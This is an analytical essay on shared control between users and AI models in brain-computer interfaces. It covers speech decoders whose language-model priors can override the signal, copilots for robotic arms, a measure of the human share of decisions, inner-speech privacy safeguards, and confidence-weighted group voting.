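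Intentions about movement are usually clearer. Maslen and Rainey describe a study in which a participant used a brain-controlled robotic arm to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. The system restricted the arm's movements, and a single decoded grasp signal triggered one of four hand actions, depending on the stage of the task. The participant gave up nearly all control over the fingers, but it was obvious whether the drink had arrived. Someone crossing a room in a brain-controlled wheelchair may likewise be glad to let the chair control its exact path.

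Maslen and Rainey hold that choosing the goal matters most for movement, but that shaping the process matters most for speech, for two reasons. First, a user cannot command a particular sentence before forming it, at least in continuous conversation. Second, people speak to express themselves, so someone who meant to break bad news gently will not be satisfied just because the news got across. Maslen and Rainey accept that designers may have to give up some speed to leave users this control.

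The contrast between moving and speaking fits typical cases well, but how much people care about the process depends more on the purpose of the act. Someone who uses a robotic arm to paint or to stroke a child's hair cares a great deal about the process, while someone who needs a nurse to clear his airway does not care how the request is worded. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) conclude in their literature review, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, that developers should settle whether a device is meant for self-expression or for functional messages before they trade control against speed. One device could also offer both, with a fast setting for getting dressed and a slower, more controlled one for discussing consent to an operation.

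Potential users seem to care about how they express themselves. In an interview study reported in the same review, people with neurological disease wanted a language model that would let them communicate in ways they valued and found familiar, especially with partners and family. They also worried that a model trained on their own words might reveal too much about them.

### Two meanings of "guidance control"

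Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two types of user control, using terms that Maslen and Rainey took from Steinert and colleagues. One is *executory control*, which covers both whether something is said and the choice of what to do, such as "turn left". In ordinary action, whether to act and what to do are decided together, since nobody can order their body to act without specifying an action. A brain-computer interface can separate them. A user might deliberately switch on a speech device and then have little control over the content, or a decoder might voice a thought that the user did not want to share.

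The second type is *guidance control*, which in the review means the ability to alter an output continuously while the system produces it. Fischer and Ravizza use the phrase differently, to mean acting from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, illustrates their meaning with a surgeon who has learned through long practice that she can rely on her technique and therefore takes responsibility for the results.

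A person can have either kind of control without the other. An archer who shoots for a good reason has guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, even though she cannot steer the arrow after releasing it. A brainwashed man may steer a wheelchair perfectly at every moment and still lack guidance control in that sense, because the mechanism he acts from is not his own. The review also calls its second type *process control*, which avoids the confusion.

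Process control over speech is hard to build. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues count approving a finished draft before a voice reads it out as executory control. Process control would need continuous feedback during the sentence, like the feedback people get from hearing themselves talk, and the decoder would have to work faster than it does now. Faster decoding would probably rely more on prediction, so trying to give users more control over their wording could increase the model's share of it.

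Sankaran and colleagues, whose recommendations the review discusses, object to describing this share as a loss. Without a language model, decoders still make so many mistakes that users often cannot say what they want, so the model gives them control they would otherwise lack. This argument is good for average sentences but weaker for unusual ones, when the speaker may most need to be exact.

### A copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

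Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested shared control of movement with four people, three healthy and one with paraplegia. The system recorded brain activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). The participant with paraplegia steered by attempting leg movements. According to a later review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracted features from the recordings. A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a running prediction, then turned these features into movement.

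Eye movements also produce electrical signals that EEG picks up, so a decoder might learn to follow a user's gaze instead of the attempted movement. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues collected training data in a task where each target's position on the screen was unrelated to the movement they asked for, so a decoder that relied on eye movements would have done badly.

In the cursor test, participants had 24 seconds to move the cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and hold it there for half a second. The copilot was a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that with the copilot's help, the healthy participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast on average and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast.

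In the second test, participants moved a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. A camera and a vision model located all eight. With the copilot on, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable block or cross. The blocks lay 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the participant still had to bring the arm close to the right one. In one version, participants moved a single block to a cross in each trial.

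| Participant | Successful trials without copilot | Successful trials with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version, the participants had to move all four blocks in a set order. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports a 93 per cent success rate for the paralysed participant with the copilot. This participant attempted only seven sequences, so the figure can't be a share of whole sequences and probably counts blocks (26 of 28). That is far better than the 10 out of 32 in the single-block trials, partly because the participant could pick up a misplaced block and try again in the longer test. A single-block trial ended as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere.

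This division of labour is close to the one that Maslen and Rainey recommend for movement. The person chose the block and the machine grasped it, but the person gave no separate signal to grasp. The copilot would have interfered with anyone who wanted to hold the arm over a block without lifting it, or to push the block aside. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the researchers had set the goals in advance and the arm recognised only blocks and crosses.

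A small change to the copilot's rule also changed how control was divided. In four of the paralysed participant's seven sequences, the arm acted only on the block or cross that scored highest on a formula combining distance and direction of movement, rather than on every one it came near. In those sequences, the arm twice failed to put a block on a cross it had reached, and once picked up the wrong block instead of the next in the order. Lee and colleagues kept these trials in their results because the mistakes made the system look worse. The participant could not have prevented the arm from picking up the wrong block by having a clearer intention.

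The results for paralysed users come from one participant. Two others with paraplegia took part for a day, but their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals, and the researchers did not continue testing them. Lee and colleagues point out that these two might have controlled a BCI in another way, for example with a different movement or a mental task. A copilot can improve a weak signal, but the experiment does not show how weak the signal can be before the copilot is guessing.

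### A speller that proposes whole phrases

Language models can also influence a choice before the user makes it, by determining which options appear. *ChatBCI* (2024) added keys to a P300 speller, which flashes letters at the user, and filled them with word suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5. Seven people first copied a sentence they had composed themselves, then improvised one from the suggestions. When improvising, they wrote 8.53 characters a minute and saved about 81 per cent of keystrokes, so a sentence of 100 characters took roughly 19 selections.

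Its successor, ChatBCI-Assist (2026), suggests whole phrases. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that researchers at Rutgers University adapted a language model to the kinds of messages that people with ALS need. The model draws on the user's earlier choices and the conversation so far. Someone who wants to say "I want water" might pick "give me water" without spelling anything. The speller also adjusts the number of flashes for each selection.

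Ten healthy participants tried the system. They wrote 19.7 characters a minute when they had to copy sentences exactly, and 30.7 when they only had to keep the meaning. These speeds were nearly two and nearly three times what they achieved with ordinary dictionary suggestions, and they found the system less tiring. The researchers have planned but not yet run trials with people who have ALS, who may have trouble keeping their eyes on the flashing letters.

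Chip.pl rightly warns against describing this as reading the brain three times faster. The number of characters rises because each selection adds a whole phrase. Participants wrote about 56 per cent faster when they did not need to keep to exact wording. The extra speed is worth it when someone is asking for a glass of water, but it may not be when they are writing to a bereaved friend.

Users of both spellers keep a good deal of executory control. They can refuse every suggestion in ChatBCI-Assist and spell the message letter by letter. They have less control over the process, since accepting a phrase means accepting the model's wording. Improvised sentences add another problem, because the user's intentions may be hazy. In the *ChatBCI* experiment, anyone could compare a copied sentence with the original, but improvised sentences had no original, and a suggestion could have supplied the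 thought as well as the words. The record speed came from the improvised task, so it is not necessarily the speed at which people expressed something they already had in mind.

### Measuring the human share

A speller's keystrokes and the weight in a blend both look like measures of how much the person contributes, but neither is a good one. Douer and Meyer proposed a more general measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They treat the person and the machine as parts of one system through which information flows, from gathering facts to analysing them, deciding and acting. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the machine's input, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

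human share = H(outcome | machine's input) / H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a classifier advises the caseworker to investigate half of all claims and to leave the other half alone. The caseworker follows the advice 95 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes. Someone who doesn't know the advice has no idea what the caseworker will do, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice can predict the decision with 95 per cent confidence, and the uncertainty left is

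−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The caseworker's share is therefore about 0.29, even though the caseworker signs every decision.

| How the caseworker decides | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 |
| Follows it 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 0.72 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

A figure like this could help courts decide legal questions, such as whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score. If the human share were very low across thousands of cases, a court would at least have a reason to look more closely at the reviewer's role.

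The last two rows of the table show why a high share is not the same as good control. The person who tosses a coin gets a perfect score because knowing the advice doesn't help predict the outcome, but the decisions don't respond to any fact about the claimants. The person who always does the opposite of what the classifier advises has plainly rejected its advice, yet scores 0 because the advice still predicts every decision.

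Scores between these extremes are ambiguous too. One caseworker departs from the advice in 5 per cent of cases because the file contains a hospital letter, and another departs from it equally often because of mouse slips. Both score 0.29. A third caseworker, who studies each file before looking at the advice and happens to agree with it 95 per cent of the time, would get the same score, although switching off the classifier would not change any of her decisions. To tell the three apart, an investigator would have to know what each would have done if the advice or the file had been different, which is close to the test that tracking requires.

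The user's share also depends on what counts as the outcome. In the wheelchair example, suppose the user and the model each command full speed left or full speed right, equally often and independently of each other. With a = 0.6, the chair always goes in the direction the model commands, so the user's share of the direction is 0. But the user affects the speed, which is full when the two agree and one-fifth of full when they don't. If the outcome is the exact velocity, there are four equally likely results, or 2 bits, and knowing the model's command leaves 1 bit, so the user's share is 0.5. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a share of 0.5 to a customer who cared only about direction.

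The measure also doesn't reflect what is at stake. Suppose a phrase speller narrows 1,024 equally likely messages to four, and the user picks each of the four equally often. The menu has removed 8 of the 10 bits of uncertainty, leaving the user a share of 0.2. That share is the same whether the four messages are different ways of asking for water, in which case the choice hardly matters, or two accept an operation and two refuse it, in which case the choice is very important.

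### Owning an utterance and answering for it

We cannot tell from a number whether the person kept the part of control that matters, so Maslen and Rainey turn to the user's own judgement. They hold that a user *owns* an utterance if she would endorse its content on critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. Her reason may be that the content fits her long-standing values, desires and beliefs, but if it doesn't, she must be able to give other reasons for standing by it.

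A decoder can reproduce a user's inner speech word for word and still produce something she doesn't own, such as an intrusive thought. Conversely, she may feel that a sentence that came mostly from the model puts her view better than she could, as people do when they say "you took the words out of my mouth." If the device predicts a phrase she has often used and endorsed, that history may be enough to make the phrase hers.

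Ownership also differs from the feeling of having acted, since a user can feel estranged from a device and still be satisfied with what it did. Ownership differs from responsibility too, which depends on how much control the user had and what she could foresee. Suppose a woman knows that her decoder makes odd substitutions when she is tired. She gives a late toast at her brother's wedding anyway, and the synthetic voice insults the bride. She may be to blame for producing the remark, since she knew the risk. It does not follow that she is to blame for its content, in the way that a guest who held that opinion and voiced it would be. Maslen and Rainey treat producing a remark and its content as separate things for which a person might deserve blame.

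The distinction is useful because the two kinds of blame call for different responses. The bride can reasonably ask for an apology and more care next time, but she has no reason to think her sister-in-law despises her. But outsiders have to take the speaker's word for what she endorses, and a guest who regretted a sincere insult would have a strong incentive to blame the decoder.

The model may also influence whether a user endorses its output. People partly find out what they think by hearing what they say. A user who hears a fluent sentence in her synthetic voice may conclude that it was what she meant, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that predictive models could influence how users see themselves in this way. Maslen and Rainey require her to reflect on the device's influence, which offers some protection if she has time to do it. For high-stakes decisions, such as consent to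 treatment, they recommend caution and stricter procedures for checking her wishes.

Rainey raises a different doubt, about users who know their device well. If the synthetic voice handles "s" sounds badly, a user who wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" might say "What a powerful little coffee" instead. She has chosen every word, and the words are accurate, but she chose them partly to avoid a fault in the voice. Another user might find that the device produces the clearest "Let us know what you think" if she imagines saying "Lettuce no watch youth ink". Rainey concludes that such users own their speech less fully than is desirable, and that speech through a device is a new way of communicating, different in kind from ordinary speech.

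The first example does not support so strong a conclusion. People who speak a second language avoid words they cannot pronounce, and we still consider the sentences theirs. On Maslen and Rainey's test, the user owns the remark about the coffee if she is happy to stand by it. But her range of expression is narrower, and if she must give up her usual vocabulary day after day, she may sound less and less like herself even though she would endorse each sentence. A test applied to one utterance at a time will not detect this.

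### Who answers when control is shared?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that "control is shared" describes the problem without identifying who must answer for the result. In legal work that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss, Bublitz and colleagues argue that the contributions to a joint output are hard to separate and that a BCI cannot bear blame or liability. If a caseworker's share of a decision is 0.29, the critic may ask who answers for the other 0.71. Describing control as shared could hide a responsibility gap by making it look like an ordinary division of labour.

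The first step in the reply is that shares of responsibility need not add up to one. If two people carelessly drop a sofa on a neighbour's bicycle, each may be fully to blame. The 0.71 is the part of the decision that varies with the classifier's advice, not an amount of blame that someone must take, and people decided to give the advice that much influence. Managers who expect a caseworker to clear ninety flags a day can be held responsible for the low human share that results.

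The blended wheelchair shows how this helps identify who should explain an accident. Suppose the chair veers right and hits a passer-by. If the user had commanded left and the manufacturer had fixed *a* at 0.6, the manufacturer should explain why the chair could overrule him in that situation. If the user had chosen a high-assistance setting after a clear warning that it performed badly in crowds, he should explain that choice. On this account, controlling the movement is separate from controlling how it is shared, and the person who decides how it is shared is often not present when the accident happens.

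Florian Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, gives a more general reason for thinking that a person can delegate part of an action and still answer for it. He distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Someone who hands a robber a wallet at once reacts at the *operational* level. Someone who weighs up the chances and pretends to have no money acts at the *strategic* level. The *moral* level involves taking responsibility and recognising what people owe one another. Richter argues that machines can operate only at the first two levels because their dispositions determine their behaviour, as with sugar dissolving in water, whereas people can bind themselves to norms. He concludes that a patient can delegate the lower levels to a device without threatening their own moral autonomy.

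This fits the robotic arm well. A person who leaves the grasp to a copilot has not given up any moral decision, provided the arm picks up what they chose. It fits speech less well, because the levels are harder to separate. Choosing one word over another can turn a criticism into an insult or a doubtful answer into consent, even when the choice looks like an operational detail. A language model that only tidies the wording may therefore affect what listeners will hold the speaker accountable for.

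The reply also leaves some cases without an answer. Suppose a model has adapted to one user over many months and produces a hurtful sentence that neither she nor the engineers had reason to expect. Nobody set a weight recklessly or ignored a warning. The shared-control view can explain how the sentence came about, and insurance can pay for any damage, but there may be nobody to blame.

In other cases someone is to blame, but investigators cannot tell who. To decide whether the chair overrode its user, they need to know what he commanded. The formula represents his command by u_person, but this is only the decoder's estimate of what he wanted, so it may have been wrong before the blending began.

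## Is the decoded signal the person's intention?

A decoder estimates what a person wanted by calculating which word, movement or choice most probably produced a recording of their brain activity. A *decoding error* is a mismatch between what the person meant to do or say and the decoder's output.

### How an expectation can outweigh a signal

Speech decoders like the one in the 2023 trial combine evidence and expectation by a form of Bayes' rule:

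p(word | signal) ∝ p(signal | word) × p(word)

The left side is the probability that the person attempted a particular word, given the recording. On the right, p(signal | word) measures how well the recording fits that word, and p(word) is the language model's prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the decoder multiplies the two terms for each candidate word and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

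Suppose a woman tries to say "I can't lie flat." The recording fits "can't" three times as well as "can", but the language model gives "can" eight times the probability of "can't" at this point in the sentence. The products are 3 × 1 = 3 for "can't" and 1 × 8 = 8 for "can", so the decoder gives "can" a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent, and displays it. The decoder would display "can't" only if the recording fitted it more than eight times as well as "can".

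The decoder has not malfunctioned. Suppose she reaches this point in 900 sentences, attempting "can" in 800 and "can't" in 100, and the signal favours the word she attempted in three cases out of four, always by 3 to 1.

| What the decoder uses | "can" correct | "can't" correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 600 of 800 | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Signal and prior | 800 of 800 | 0 of 100 | 89% |

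The prior raises her overall accuracy from 75 to 89 per cent, but she can no longer say "can't". An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy, in the last column, would miss this loss.

She might get the word through by repeating it. If the decoder combined two attempts whose errors were independent, the signal would favour "can't" by 9 to 1, which just beats the prior. If it treated the second attempt as a new sentence, it would display "can" twice. Engineers can also weaken the prior. Taking its square root, for example, reduces it from 8 to about 2.8, so "can't" wins narrowly. But a weaker prior also corrects fewer of the signal's errors.

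A restricted vocabulary is also a prior, and a much stricter one. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tests a decoder on 200 sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water or for help with turning over, using a vocabulary of 92 words. Every other word has a prior probability of zero, so the decoder could not produce it however clear the signal was.

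Something like the lost "can't" happens in real data. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026), a company's technical report on decoding words from magnetic recordings of the brain, found that some words received informative scores but still consistently lost to competing words. Yang and Duan got better results from the same brain features by training the rule that chooses among the candidates. The competing words may not have won because of a language model's prior, but the speaker still loses the word, and the fault lies in how the system uses the signal.

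Investigators can diagnose such a fault only if they can inspect the two terms separately. Some newer systems use a single trained network to turn brain activity into sentences. If such a network displays "can", it may be much harder to find out that her brain activity favoured "can't". *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, reports that one of these systems, BIT, had an error rate of 10.22 per cent, compared with 24.69 per cent for an earlier system of the same type, although systems with a separate language stage still did better on that benchmark.

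### Fluent sentences that the signal does not support

Researchers at Meta and several European institutions have built Brain2Qwerty v2, a decoder that reconstructs typed sentences without surgery and relies on a much more powerful language model than the one in the 2023 trial. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Nine people spent ten hours each in a scanner and typed about 22,000 sentences in all while it recorded their brain activity by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the skull. The volunteers were healthy, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. They heard each sentence, paused, and then typed it without seeing the text on a screen. The useful signal came mainly from the motor cortex, which controls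 the fingers, so the system decodes attempts to type rather than thoughts in general.

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, which needed to know when the person pressed each key. *Text Without Typing* describes the second, which doesn't need this information and works in three stages. An encoder turns the recording into a string of characters. A second network groups the characters into words and converts each word into the numerical form that a language model uses. The language model Qwen3-4B, which the researchers fine-tuned on the volunteers' data, then turns the characters and word representations into a sentence.

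The Decoder compares the full system with the encoder alone and with the encoder plus an n-gram model, the kind of model used in the first version. An n-gram model corrects short strings of letters based on how often they appear in ordinary text.

| System | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full Brain2Qwerty v2 | 39% | 31% |

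The large language model produced the fewest wrong words and the most wrong characters. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, explains that this can happen because the model generates the sentence piece by piece and uses the encoder's characters as only one of its inputs, so it can depart from them entirely.

An invented example has ten sentences, each with six five-letter words. In each of eight sentences, the encoder gets six letters wrong, spread over three words. In each of the other two, the signal is poor, and the encoder gets 15 letters wrong, spread over all six words. In total, 36 of 60 words (60 per cent) and 78 of 300 letters (26 per cent) are wrong.

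Now a language model rewrites all ten sentences. In each of the eight better sentences, it repairs two of the three damaged words and replaces the third with a different English word that has four wrong letters. It replaces both poor sentences with fluent English unrelated to the target, getting 27 of 30 letters wrong in each. Only 20 words are now wrong (33 per cent), but 86 letters are wrong (29 per cent). The poor sentences got much worse measured in letters, but their word error rate stayed the same because every word in them was already wrong.

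The Decoder describes a case from the volunteer with the worst results, in which the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". It reports that Zhang and colleagues consider words and meaning more relevant than letters, because communication depends on meaning. That is a reasonable way to measure how often a message gets through, but it leaves out what happens when one doesn't. By removing spelling mistakes, the language model also removes evidence that the decoder was guessing. A nurse who reads "cxrs arw nit alloqed" can see that something has gone wrong and will ask again, but if the message is about someone falling down the stairs, the nurse may go and look for her.

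Departing from the signal can also bring the output closer to what someone meant. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) notes that the system corrects people's typing slips. When a finger hits the wrong key, the corrected text matches the person's intention better than an exact record of the movement would. Unfortunately, the corrected slip and the invented staircase look equally fluent on the screen, so fluency doesn't show which one the person meant.

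Researchers can test how much a decoder relies on brain data by replacing that data with noise or synthetic signals. *Removing Timing Shortcuts* reports that the first Brain2Qwerty's accuracy on characters, averaged so that rare ones count as much as common ones, fell from 37.0 to 6.5 per cent when synthetic signals replaced real brain data, so that decoder clearly depended on the person. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes much weaker cases, in which the output of some systems scored 0.830 for similarity of meaning to the target, but noise controls scored 0.819, which means a system can get almost all of that score without brain data.

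Public claims about Brain2Qwerty v2 also need some care. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls it capable of real-time decoding and says more than half of the best participant's sentences had at most one wrong word. The Decoder puts that share at 47 per cent and says the system is not yet usable in real time. A more basic difficulty, according to The Next Web (2026), is that the system learns from people who can type, while those who most need it cannot.

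### What an error rate means in conversation

Implants do far better. In the study of Casey Harrell's two years of home use, word accuracy was 99.2 per cent. If errors are independent, about 15 per cent of 20-word messages would contain at least one error (1 − 0.992^20), so someone who sends 50 of them a day would send seven or eight with a mistake.

Most mistakes will be harmless, such as decoding "the" as "a". But if one in twenty reversed the meaning, such as decoding "can't" as "can", the same person would say the opposite of what they meant about once every two and a half days.

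Errors are probably not independent, since a language model chooses neighbouring words to fit one another. If errors always came in pairs, only about 8 per cent of the messages would contain any, but each of those would have two wrong words that fit together, which a listener might find harder to notice. Names, unusual requests and unexpected refusals are likely to be decoded less accurately than the 99.2 per cent average, because the language model gives them a low prior probability.

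To calculate any of these rates, researchers need to know what the person was trying to say. In a copying task they know because they supplied the sentence, but in free speech only the speaker knows, and a speaker with a hazy intention may not. Someone who communicates mainly through the decoder may also have to use it to report its mistakes. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured on copied sentences applies to conversation.

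Letting users mark their sentences as right or wrong with an eye tracker, as the man in the 2024 trial could, avoids the circularity but measures only the share of sentences they are willing to accept. Correcting a sentence takes effort, so a tired user may accept one that is nearly right. Researchers could learn somewhat more by asking a user to describe a picture that only the user has seen, then checking the decoded description against the picture. This would expose a factual error, but not a sentence that was true of the picture and still differed from what the user had tried to say.

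### Attempted speech

When someone tries to speak, the brain activity follows a decision to say something. Of the signals used to decode language, this is the closest to an intention to communicate, but a decoding error can still make the output differ from what the person meant, as the lost "can't" shows.

On the view that a person must decide, the woman who attempted "I can't lie flat" met the requirement, because she chose the words and started the sentence herself. But the displayed sentence did not carry out her decision, so her control depends on whether she can stop it before a voice reads it aloud. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition fails for the word "can", which would have appeared whichever word she attempted, even if her other words respond perfectly to her reasons.

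On the tool view, her responsibility depends on what she knew. If she had learned that the decoder tends to drop negatives, she could have said "It is impossible for me to lie flat", and she took some risk by not doing so when it mattered. If nobody had told her, she is not to blame for misleading the nurse. On the shared-control view, the model affected only a few letters of the sentence, but the change reversed its meaning.

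### Inner speech and the password

Trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, and some would rather imagine the words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied four people with implanted electrodes, including the woman from the 2023 speech trial and the man from the 2024 one. They found that in parts of the motor cortex, imagining a word produces a pattern similar to trying to say it, but weaker.

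Three of the participants used a real-time decoder for sentences they only imagined saying. It got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting to speak because it took less physical effort and looked more neutral to others.

The similarity also means that a device might pick up words a person wants to keep private. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, and it could decode inner speech better than chance. They then looked for inner speech they had not asked for, while two participants counted coloured shapes of a certain kind in a grid. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the participants counted. An ordinary language model might have imposed that order, because "four" often follows "three" in text, so the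 researchers used one that rated each number independently of its neighbours. The rising sequence must therefore have come from the participants' brain activity.

When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think of, say, a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they were asked to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish it because they could not tell whether it represented what the participants had thought. Free speech poses the same problem in a milder form. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, argue that nobody can collect a dataset that pairs brain activity with spontaneous inner monologue. They had a participant read silently instead, so that at least the words were set in advance.

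Activity in these areas can be clearly decodable without being an attempt to communicate. For one participant in Kunz and colleagues' study, a classifier identified which of seven words she was hearing with 92.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 per cent when she tried to say them aloud.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first, for devices that decode attempted speech, uses a difference in average brain activity between attempting and imagining speech, which they call a *motor-intent* dimension. They gave the decoder examples of inner speech labelled as silence, and it learned to ignore them while decoding attempted speech as well as before. So far they have shown this only on recorded data. The second, for devices that decode inner speech, is a lock that opens when the user imagines a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether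 she had imagined the keyword 98.75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 93 per cent. A person who wears such a device all day would give it many more than 80 chances to open by mistake.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) argues that decoded content should enter ordinary communication only if the person can recognise it, has confirmed it as their expression, and can have it attributed to them. Using the keyword to open the lock is a deliberate act, which the signal alone lacks, so it partly meets the demand of those who want a person to decide. But it confirms only that she wants to speak. Once the lock is open, the decoder may output a passing remark to herself along with the sentence she meant to share.

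Under the tracking condition, a decoder that speaks a user's silent counting aloud makes an error even if every number is correct. She is counting to get the total, which is not a reason to announce each number. Training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence improves tracking, because its output then depends on whether she is trying to speak. The tracing condition would also require someone, perhaps the engineer who sets the lock, to understand how often the lock fails.

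On the tool view, nobody deserves blame for having a thought, as in Miller's case of Paul and the glass of water. A user who forgets to lock the device before a family dinner may be slightly careless, but a manufacturer that sells it without a lock is much more careless. A different worry about shared control is that a weaker signal gives the model more influence over the output. If imagining "can't" produced evidence favoring it by only 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the same prior would give "can" a probability of 8/10. The user would save effort but have less influence over the words.

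### Activity before a reported intention

People usually know when they are rehearsing a sentence or counting in their heads. But a decoder might also act on neural activity that occurs before a person is aware of intending anything. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which neurons in frontal areas became active up to about 1.5 seconds before people reported an intention to move. The paper's own experiment concerned the primary motor cortex, the last cortical stage before a movement and the usual site for implants that restore movement.

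The participant was a paralysed man with electrodes in the brain's hand area. When a decoder detected that he intended to close his hand, electrical stimulation of his muscles closed it around a ball, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. He chose when to move while watching a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the dot had been when he intended to move, when he moved, or when he heard the tone. The researchers could remove the intention, the movement or the tone, for instance by closing his hand when he had not intended to close it.

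Noel and colleagues found that activity in a participant's motor cortex began to rise, on average, 14 milliseconds after the moment he said he had intended to move. They put the uncertainty at around 120 milliseconds either way, so the two roughly coincided. On this evidence, a decoder in the primary motor cortex need not be far ahead of the user's awareness, while one in a frontal area might be.

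However, this evidence is thin because it comes from one man, who reported his own hand movements as happening about half a second earlier than they did. When he reported having intended to move also depended on what happened next. If the researchers switched off the stimulation, so that his hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when the hand closed. The reported time of an intention is therefore partly a reconstruction, which makes it unreliable for judging whether a machine acted too soon. Researchers also disagree about whether the early frontal activity is a decision already made or a growing readiness that makes a decision more likely.

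Some engineers want to use the neural activity that precedes a movement. *NI-ACT* (2026) describes an interface that reads the goal of a reach from the cortex once, at the start of a task, and leaves the movements to a robot's own trained control system. This would spare users the work of steering an arm centimetre by centimetre. In its tests, the neural signal alone determined which object the robot grasped. The premotor cortex carried the goal more strongly than the primary motor cortex, even when the decoder used only activity from before the cue to move. But a person can have a goal ready without deciding to act on it, as when someone prepares to interrupt a speaker and then keeps quiet.

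Those who require a person to decide would therefore object to a robot that grasps as soon as it detects the goal, for the same reason Koecke rejects a gun that fires before the soldier is aware of a target. They could accept a robot that turns towards the cup and waits.

The tracking account is more permissive because it does not require awareness. Habits can respond to reasons too, and people act out of habit without being aware of an intention. The difficulty is that the robot may act before the user's reasons change. If it acts a second and a half early and a friend reaches for the same cup in that interval, the user has a new reason to hold back, but the robot has already moved.

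On the tool view, blame for a premature grasp would fall on an earlier choice. The user cannot be careless about a signal she did not know she was producing, but she can be careless in switching on such an arm near a toddler. On the shared-control view, she has given up half of her executory control, because her brain activity determines which object the arm takes and the system determines when.

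### Votes weighted by decoded confidence

A decoder can also estimate something *about* a decision, such as how confident the person is. Davide Valeriani, Riccardo Poli and colleagues helped develop *collaborative* BCIs, which are passive BCIs that use such estimates to weight each person's vote in a group.

Suppose three people watch a video feed and vote on whether a vehicle is a target. Two vote yes, and the decoder estimates that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The third votes no, with an estimated 80 per cent chance of being right. Together, the two yes votes give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in favour of yes, while the no vote gives odds of 4 in favour of no. If their errors are independent and the estimates are accurate, the group should answer no, even though the majority voted yes.

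Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, tried a version of this with 23 people. Participants saw a landscape from a simulated drone and pressed a joystick button to classify objects as targets or non-targets. In some sessions the researchers halved the light, which lowered accuracy from about 94 to 78 per cent. A classifier used brain activity from before each response to estimate the response's correctness, which is related to confidence but distinct from it.

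In the dark sessions, the classifier was right 61.4 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 50 per cent, but a classifier that labelled every decision "correct" would have been right about 78 per cent of the time. Their classifier correctly labelled 65 per cent of the correct decisions and only 46 per cent of the incorrect ones. On those averages, a "correct" label should raise the odds that a decision was correct by a factor of only about 1.2.

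Many weak signals can still be accurate when combined. Baker and colleagues simulated teams from the recorded responses and looked at trials where the vote was tied or within one vote of a tie. Weighting the votes by the brain signal gave the right answer in 57 per cent of these trials for teams of two, and 88 per cent for teams of 16. In good light, where there had been too few mistakes for the classifier to learn from, the same method lowered accuracy towards 10 per cent. Across all trials, an unweighted majority vote in teams of 16 was already right at least 94 per cent of the time.

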